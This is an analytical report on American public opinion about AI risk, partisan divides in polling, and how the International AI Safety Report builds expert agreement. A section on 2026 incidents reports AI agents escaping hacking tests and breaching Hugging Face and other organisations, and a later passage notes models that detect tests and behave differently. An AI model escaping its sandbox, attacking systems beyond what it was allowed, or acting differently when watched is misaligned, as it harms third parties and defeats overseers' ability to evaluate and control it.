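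Smoking declined faster among American doctors than among the public. A 1994 analysis by David Nelson and colleagues found that the share of physicians who smoked fell from about 19% in the mid-1970s to about 3% in 1990–91, when roughly a quarter of all adults still smoked. A profession that adopts a finding can pass it on for decades, through advice, training and technical standards, to people who never follow the debate.

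Beliefs in a population can also shift without any individual changing their mind. For example, Republicans under 30 are about 32 points more likely than those aged 65 and over to say humans are the main cause of warming. If young adults with the younger group's views replaced 1.5% of Republicans each year, and those they replaced held the older group's views, acceptance would rise by 0.015 × 32, or about half a point a year. Over a decade, that is about 5 points, as much as the wildfires added nearby, and the gain would not fade. But this depends on young Republicans keeping their views as they age, and so far Republican acceptance has not risen. The share of Republicans who say the effects of warming have begun has even fallen since 1998, despite firmer scientific assessments.

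A sudden change in opinion can look gradual when polls are far apart. *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in a Pew survey of 22–28 June 2026, before that summer's AI incidents. That was up from 37% in 2021, an average of 3 points a year. But Pew's surveys in between show that nearly all of the rise happened in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the figure went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It then stayed roughly level. Among under-30s, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026, so most of their increase came in the last two years.

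### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, breaking into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 26 August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

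The Hugging Face attack was sudden and uncommon and suggested worse to come, so it meets most of Birkland's conditions. But the public learned about it in stages over six weeks, and few people outside the two companies could see any harm to themselves.

Navigator Research, a left-leaning polling project, has asked American registered voters the same questions about AI since before the incidents. For one question, voters choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The table combines figures from two Navigator Research reports, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and from Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026). A dash means these reports give no figure.

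| Share of voters | Dec 2025 | Aug 2026 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place AI among the top five issues | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| View AI favourably | 49% | – | 42% | 46% |
| View AI unfavourably | 41% | – | 51% | 45% |
| Want more regulation of AI | 60% | – | – | 66% |

The share of respondents who chose AI tripled in ten months, but it was still far below the 61% who chose inflation in October. The December survey had 1,000 respondents, according to Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025). If the later surveys were about as large, each of the three increases is bigger than chance alone would usually produce.

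The timing does not clearly link the rise to the Hugging Face attack. By August, when the attack was already public, AI had gained only 4 points in eight months. The first news of the attack is unlikely to have added more than that, unless something else was holding the figure down. The other 10 points came between August and early October. Voters may have taken time to register the incidents, especially as METR's detailed account did not appear until late August, or they may have been responding to what people said about AI in September.

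Net favourability towards AI, the favourable share minus the unfavourable, fell from +8 in December to −9 in September, then partly recovered to +1 in October. Among Republicans it rose by 16 points between the last two surveys, in the weeks after President Trump met technology executives and argued that the companies should regulate themselves. In October more voters than ever wanted politicians to deal with AI, but fewer disliked it than a month earlier. Most voters already supported more regulation in December, and that support had since risen by 6 points, a real but modest change.

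None of these questions measures belief in a particular danger. The nearest available figures measure concern that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives. Those dates are too far apart to isolate the effect of the summer's incidents.

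In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Lange gives no earlier figure for that question, so the 73% is not evidence that the incidents changed anything. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But the poll had 1,277 respondents, and about as many the month before, so a change of 3 points could easily be chance.

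Federal law had not changed by then. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that figures as far apart as the progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon had called for federal action, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November and Trump favoured fast development. In Kingdon's terms, the public had come to see a problem and proposals to address it existed, but the politics were unfavourable.

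### Why the polls cannot isolate the incidents

There were four other influences in the same months. In early September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down, and other industry leaders agreed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of companies calling for a slowdown. Navigator Research found that 83% of voters were unfamiliar with Amodei, so any effect his warning had must have come mainly from the headlines. The incidents also partly caused the warnings, so subtracting the warnings' effect would remove some of the incidents' own influence.

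Disputes over data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are a separate problem. According to Boudreau, the share of voters opposed to building one locally rose from 32% in December to 58% in September, and voters' biggest worry was the cost of energy. A voter who ranks AI among the top five issues may therefore be thinking of electricity bills rather than rogue agents. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the year. Candidates took up the subject before the elections of 3 November, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes data centres as prominent in major races. Navigator asked voters what they want from Congress, a question that a campaign makes them think about.

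Navigator measured salience four times, which leaves three changes to explain, and there are at least five possible causes: the incidents, the resignation, the leaders' warnings, the data centres and the campaign. Many combinations of these would fit the figures equally well. Worry was also growing beforehand. In December 2025 Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

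A cleaner estimate would need interviews from the days just before and just after 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack and little else had changed. A pollster who was interviewing people that week could still produce one by comparing answers from before and after the disclosure. Pew's June survey ended 18 days before the disclosure. Because Pew uses a standing panel, it can ask the same people the same question again, but their answers would now reflect everything that has happened since.

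Researchers could also compare countries, as they did after Fukushima. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven. The American midterms and local data-centre disputes should matter much less to voters in Germany or Brazil. If asking the same questions now showed a similar rise there, the incidents and warnings would be the more likely causes, whereas a change only in the United States would suggest domestic politics.

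## Has opinion on AI risk already split by party?

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI to a similar degree, but since 2024 they have switched positions on whether to trust the government and companies with it. By September 2026 they also seemed to disagree about how fast AI should develop. Most of these differences are far smaller than the 54-point gap Pew finds on whether humans are the main cause of global warming, and their size depends heavily on the question asked.

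### The longest series

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The share was higher among Republicans in 2021 and 2023, but Republicans' share fell from about 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

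The figures since December 2022 are the most comparable, because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do before asking (Pew Research Center, *Wave 195*, 2026, footnote).

The parties' figures may have been equal in June 2025 only because one was rising while the other fell. If each had kept changing at its earlier rate, about 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would have been more concerned than excited a year later. Pew's survey of June 2026 put the national figure at 52%, which is compatible with a new gap or with none. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) broke that figure down by age but not by party.

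### Trust changed sides

Pew Research Center's clearest evidence of a change between the parties concerns trust. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers to two questions in 2024 and February 2026.

| Share with little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 and 2026 | Republicans, 2024 and 2026 | All adults, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54%, 74% | 70%, 61% | 62%, 67% |
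| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59%, 65% | 60%, 53% | 59%, 59% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more doubtful about the government than Democrats to being 13 points less doubtful. The national figure for doubt about companies did not change, but the parties went from almost level to 12 points apart.

The obvious explanation for the first change is the presidency. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was in office in 2024 and Donald Trump, a Republican, in 2026, and each party's supporters doubted the government more when the other party ran it. The change had appeared by March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew's question differs from the one in the table, but Trump had had little time to build a record on AI, so many people were probably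 judging the president more than his policy. More than half of Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans, so Democrats did not distrust regulators in general.

Policy may still explain part of the change. Trump's administration favours deregulation, which gave Democrats who want strict rules good reason to lose confidence in it. If the main cause is instead which party holds the presidency, the gap between the parties should reverse again soon after a Democrat takes office, before any new policy has had time to work.

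The presidency does not as easily explain why views of companies and of the technology itself also shifted. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, that share had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed.

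People may have come to associate AI with the Trump administration. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps in the same direction. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Republicans therefore had less reason to link Anthropic with Trump, which would explain the smaller gap. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single company with no earlier score to compare.

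### What worries both parties

The parties are closer on the dangers themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. But "somewhat" is an easy answer to give, and a total that includes it can hide differences in how strongly people feel.

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed a nationally representative sample in April 2025. They found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Strict government regulation of AI had the support of 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a 12-point gap. The researchers describe the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, partly because party made no significant difference after they controlled for race, education, age,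 income and ideology. But Democrats are mostly liberal and Republicans mostly conservative, so controlling for ideology removes much of any divide between the parties.

The best evidence on change during 2026 comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that asked mostly the same people the same questions in February to March and again in June to July. In total, 1,241 people took part in both rounds. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, though those rises may be due to chance. Opposition to a new data centre nearby rose much more, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. On both questions, the gap between the parties narrowed slightly. The second round ended on 19 July 2026,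 before most of that summer's news about AI agents and before industry leaders called for a slowdown.

In late September the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times reported that most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on this and on protecting workers.

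### Where they disagree

In the same AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans were more likely to want the government to prioritize economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to want it to limit environmental harm.

The partisan gap over AI's pace may be new. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. That 5-point gap widened by roughly 20 points between the two polls. If each poll interviewed about 400 supporters of each party, chance alone would rarely widen it by more than about 9 points. But the two firms recruit people differently and did not use identical wording, so part of the widening may come from the method.

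Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September about extinction and a pause in AI development, and grouped them by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% on the left favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 28% wanted it to continue, compared with 44% and 40% on the right. In the whole sample, 22% did not know, compared with 13% on the left and 16% on the right, so people who had voted for neither main candidate must have been much less sure. If they made up a third of the sample, more than a third of them had no opinion.

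ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computers and of many jobs being lost. The parties differed more over human extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rated a high risk, and most over economic inequality (66% and 36%).

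The table groups the main results by type of question. The Politico figures, which The Blaze reported, compare voters on the left and right.

| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | | | | |
| At least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
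| Significant risk of destroying humanity, or almost certain to | The Blaze, September 2026 | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| **Pace** | | | | |
| Advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Should pause development | The Blaze, September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
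| **Regulation** | | | | |
| Government should regulate strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| **Trust** | | | | |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |

People can agree that humans should control AI but disagree about how fast to develop it, because control is a goal and pace is a way of reaching it. Suppose two voters both fear losing control of AI. One wants American companies to slow down so that researchers have time to make their systems safe. The other thinks a slowdown would let China build the most powerful systems first, with fewer safeguards. Both would tell AP-NORC that human control is extremely important, but only the first would say that AI is developing too fast.

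Opinion on the environment in the 1990s looked similar to opinion on AI now. Disagreement over climate policy then spread to the science, despite earlier agreement about the danger. Opinion on AI will not necessarily follow the same course.

### Why the polls do not form one trend

The poll questions about extinction differ too much to show a trend in the partisan gap. Many people who think AI could eventually threaten humanity would not call the risk high. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023 three in four supporters of each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, commissioned that survey. Compared with that result, the later gaps of 7, 9 and 16 points would suggest a steadily growing split. But the same comparison would also imply that the share of Democrats who fear extinction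 fell from about 75% to 40%, during years when other polls found Democrats growing more worried.

Even within one poll, the size of the partisan gap depends on which levels of concern are counted. In the Politico survey, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so there was no gap. Adding those who saw a significant risk produces a gap of 9 points, and also adding those who saw a moderate risk widens it to 11.

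Inequality is a sharper example. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* described "rare bipartisan agreement" in December 2025, when more than four in ten voters in each party expected AI to widen the income gap. Ten months later, ABC News reported a 30-point gap between the parties on the same subject. Opinion may have divided in the meantime, but the questions also differed. Fox asked whether inequality would increase, decrease or stay the same, while ABC asked how high the risk was. A Republican could expect inequality to grow without considering it a high risk.

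Questions that mention China have produced three different partisan patterns. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of each party chose the careful approach. In the December 2025 Fox poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China, and Democrats were more cautious than Republicans. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked in March 2026 whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict regulation that might let China take the lead. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk (48% to 42%), although a difference that small may be chance.

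Answer options matter too, because a forced choice makes people look more loyal to their party on AI than they are. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll also offered "both equally" and "neither". In that poll, 26% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither, the largest "neither" share for any of the 13 issues covered (Ipsos, 2026).

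Questions that a pollster has repeated in the same words are a better guide, and most show concern about AI growing more on the left than elsewhere. Pew found that Democrats became more concerned between 2023 and 2025 and Republicans less. After 2024, Democrats lost confidence in government regulation, companies and AI itself, while Republicans gained it. In YouGov's polling between 2023 and September 2026, fear that AI could end humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Fox found that worry about AI had grown over two years by 10 points among Democrats and 7 points among all voters. The Annenberg survey is the exception, but it covers only four months.

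Republicans were initially more worried than Democrats, so this shift first narrowed the gap between the parties and then, on several measures, reversed it, an early stage of partisan sorting.

### What politicians have told voters

For several years, party leaders gave voters few clear signals about AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. States that passed such laws would have lost federal funding. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium, as Eichen and colleagues recount, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican voters who followed the dispute would have heard prominent Republicans on both sides.

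Democratic leaders were slow to take up the issue. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position in December 2025 on a new Republican attempt to block state AI laws. In a poll published by the campaign group Demand Progress, 56% of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to fight the attempt. The poll also found that 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

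Politicians' positions on AI risk became clearer in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent allied with the Democrats, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, and he called warnings about AI a "hoax". After meeting technology executives on 29 September, he announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Yet Trump's ally Steve Bannon, like Sanders, had called for federal action.

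The timing is consistent with Republicans following Trump. Fewer Republicans said AI was moving too fast in late September than in YouGov's May poll, and Navigator Research recorded a 16-point rise in their net opinion of AI around the time of the White House meeting. But several company leaders also called for a slowdown in September, and voters may have reacted to them. Trump may also have been responding to Republican voters who already liked AI. In April, 53% of Republicans told Fox they viewed it favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

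Most people have not yet adopted their party's position on AI, and may not know what it is. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. In an NBC News survey of registered voters that spring, a third thought both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done better than him on eight issues (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). AI regulation had the smallest party gap of the eight, but the gap was still 65 points, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying she would have done better, evidently because people with no firm view on AI policy still had one on Harris and Trump.

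Low salience also gives leaders an opportunity to change voters' minds. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed considered human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Voters who rarely think about an issue have little reason to find out where their party stands, but candidates in the 3 November elections may give them one. An exit poll with a question about AI would then show how the two parties' voters differ, but it could not show whether the campaign had divided them unless a poll from an earlier election had included the same question.

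### How an issue becomes partisan

State legislatures dealt with AI before most voters had views on it. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and conducted four case studies of AI laws. They looked for four possible triggers of party conflict: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

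The survey found that legislators in both parties largely agreed on the problem but disagreed on the remedy, much like the public in the 2026 polls. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Republicans also gave far more weight to the views of private companies than Democrats did.

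The laws show how the first two triggers work. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. That year, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, a small bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some of those employers to report applicants' race.

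In 2021 Colorado's legislature divided strictly by party over a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Insurers had testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, but no academics had appeared. In 2022 a bill to restrict facial recognition won votes from both parties, and six academics testified or submitted evidence in favour of it. Their support may have reassured Republicans, but the bills also differed in subject and in which companies objected, and those differences could explain the votes too.

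Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a less divisive policy area "subsystem shopping". A politician who wants a law on AI in hiring can present it as a matter of privacy, where the parties have more in common, or of racial justice, where they already disagree. Politicians have less freedom to choose as each party claims parts of the issue and lobbyists organise. The evidence is limited because only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied and they studied only bills that became law. None of those bills concerned the loss of control over advanced AI.

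Some differences between the parties have little to do with politics. Democrats used AI more at work than Republicans because of the jobs they held. In a Gallup panel of workers analyzed in *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs in early 2026. The gap was statistically insignificant among workers with similar education, and it reversed among those who also worked in similar occupations and industries.

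That explanation did not work for fears of losing a job to AI. The parties were indistinguishable on this through 2025, but by early 2026 they were 4.2 points apart. Education and occupation also cannot easily explain the reversals in trust, because neither changes fast enough among a party's supporters to reverse the party's opinion in two years.

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Public Opinion Quarterly in which Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on their beliefs about AI's economic effects. The researchers used a statistical method to sort respondents into four groups by their patterns of answers. The most optimistic group expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and supported retraining for those who lost their jobs. The group that felt most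 threatened expected companies to replace workers to save money, and wanted the government to delay or prevent job losses.

These beliefs aligned with people's existing political preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit the division. A single survey can show that beliefs correlate with party, but not that the correlation has strengthened. This survey was about jobs and prices, and people who agree about those may still disagree about whether AI could escape human control.

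### Other countries and the missing experiment

Outside the United States, there is little evidence on AI opinion by party. Borwein's study includes Canada, but Canada's economy and politics have much in common with America's. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support for regulation in all seven countries they surveyed, but a national majority can hide a party divide, as the American figures show. On climate change, ideology predicted doubt much more weakly in most other countries than in the United States. The same may prove true of AI, or parties elsewhere may not have taken sides yet.

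None of these researchers randomly varied which politician delivered a message about AI, and no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of party cues on beliefs about AI risk. A researcher could test this simply by showing people the same call to slow AI development and attributing it at random to Trump, Sanders, a group of scientists or nobody. If Republicans agreed more when the call was attributed to Trump and less when it was attributed to Sanders, the politicians' names would be the cause, because nothing else would differ.

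The experiment would need about 1,600 Republicans for each version of the message, or about 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect among them. Comparing the parties would require as many Democrats. The experiment would be most informative before voters learn where each leader stands, because a Republican who already knows that Trump opposes a slowdown may not believe a message in which he supports one.

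## Can the International AI Safety Report build agreement as earlier assessments did?

The experts who contribute to the International AI Safety Report broadly agree on what AI systems can do now and how criminals misuse them. They disagree about whether people could lose control of future systems. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, declined to back the second edition. Ozone and climate scientists also disagreed at first about the size of the danger, but they could measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas AI researchers depend on companies for much of their evidence.

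### Who writes the report and who can change it

Governments requested the report at the Bletchley Park summit, and the first edition came out in January 2025 with contributions from 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). The writers issued two interim updates over the next year because AI capabilities were changing quickly. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

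Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, has ultimate responsibility for it and leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a wider group then reviews the whole text. For the second edition, that group included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which build the systems under review. It also included an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The writers decide which comments to use.

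The IPCC gives governments much more power than the International AI Safety Report does. Their delegates must agree on every line of a summary, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. In April 2014 delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of the volume on mitigation, although the figures stayed in the full report. David Victor, one of the volume's authors, and two colleagues criticised the deletion in *Science* that July. But this process produces a text that governments have accepted and cannot easily dispute when they negotiate. Bengio's team avoids the deletions and the delay, but a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that no government approved it.

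Government approval does not seem to persuade a government's own supporters, however. Delegates from George W. Bush's administration joined in approving the IPCC's 2007 summary, which called warming unequivocal. But the share of Republicans who believed the effects of warming had begun fell sharply over the next three years. If governments approved the AI report line by line, they might find it harder to disown at a summit, but there is little reason to expect the public to accept it sooner.

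Neither the IPCC nor Bengio's team recommends policies, so a government can accept a finding about a risk without committing itself to a remedy it opposes. This does not fully protect the science from political opposition. American conservatives could see that the climate findings pointed towards regulation, and many came to doubt them.

### What the experts agree on

Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" on their core findings that AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, that the evidence for several risks has grown, and that current ways of managing those risks are improving but insufficient. They do not quantify this agreement, so it cannot be used for a consensus message like the 97% figure for climate.

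The best-established risks are those already causing harm. People use AI to produce material for fraud and blackmail and to make sexual images of others without their consent. Criminals and groups linked to governments use it in cyberattacks. Even for these risks, researchers don't know how much harm occurs. Cyberattacks of several kinds have become more common, for example, but better detection could explain part of the recorded increase.

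There is also strong laboratory evidence that AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes test results less reliable. Experts disagree about what this implies for future systems.

Experts also disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists who agree on these results still make different forecasts, partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

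### How far experts disagree about losing control

Experts are most deeply divided over loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some think this could end in human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. For loss of control to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed them to use it.

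Moderate disagreements about each step can produce a much larger one about the result. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the first step at 80%, and the chances of the second and third, if the earlier steps happen, at 50% each. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%. Another expert who puts them at 30%, 10% and 20% gets 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6%. The experts differ by at most a factor of five on any one step, but by a factor of about 33 on the outcome.

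Surveys show a spread of this kind. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

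Discussion does not necessarily bring estimates of AI risk closer together. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even though they spent months exchanging arguments.

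Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may have persuaded those who read them, or people already worried may have been more likely to seek them out.

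All these surveys predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, so opinion may have changed since. Their results also can't be compared directly with the finding that 90–100% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, because that finding concerns the cause of a change that scientists have measured. Climate scientists would probably disagree much more if asked to estimate the chance that warming will destroy civilisation. A fair summary of expert opinion on AI would report agreement on each finding separately, because a single figure for "AI risk" would mislead people whether it was high or low.

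### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to decide what to do while experts are still divided. If they act early, they may impose rules that do not work and are hard to remove, but serious harm may come first if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

One finding shows why research does not quickly resolve disagreement about AI risks. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Such knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon, but that person would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. To measure how much AI helps, researchers compare novices who have it with novices who have only the internet. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that require similar skills. Early studies found little or no effect,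 though some were small. A later one, which used AI systems without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially.

A government that restricted such systems now might slow medical research to prevent a danger that turned out to be small. But if it waited and developers released the systems, it could not undo the consequences. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of specialised AI tools for biology that found 23% of the best-performing ones had high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5% were fully open source.

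The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year. If a study takes a year to run and publish, the agents in use when it appears would be able to complete tasks more than three times as long as the agents it tested could. METR, which produced the estimate, has since found faster growth from 2024 onwards.

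If regulators wait for better research on AI, they may get a clear answer about a model that few people still use. Regulators of ozone-depleting chemicals did not have this problem. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences advised waiting up to two years before regulating CFCs. Its estimates were uncertain, but the chemicals would be the same in 1978.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

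In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson asked why some assessments influence decisions and others do not. They concluded that influence depends on relevance to users, scientific credibility, and legitimacy among those affected, the same three criteria that the National Academies committee used. Different audiences can judge the same assessment differently, and a change that satisfies one audience can lose the support of another.

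The AI report is highly relevant to officials. Bengio and colleagues discuss the choices policymakers face on each risk, and for the second edition they added forecasts and scenarios of AI progress to 2030. They narrowed the subject to risks from the most advanced systems, leaving out environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. That probably made the report more useful to specialists but less relevant to the many American voters who oppose local data centres because of energy costs.

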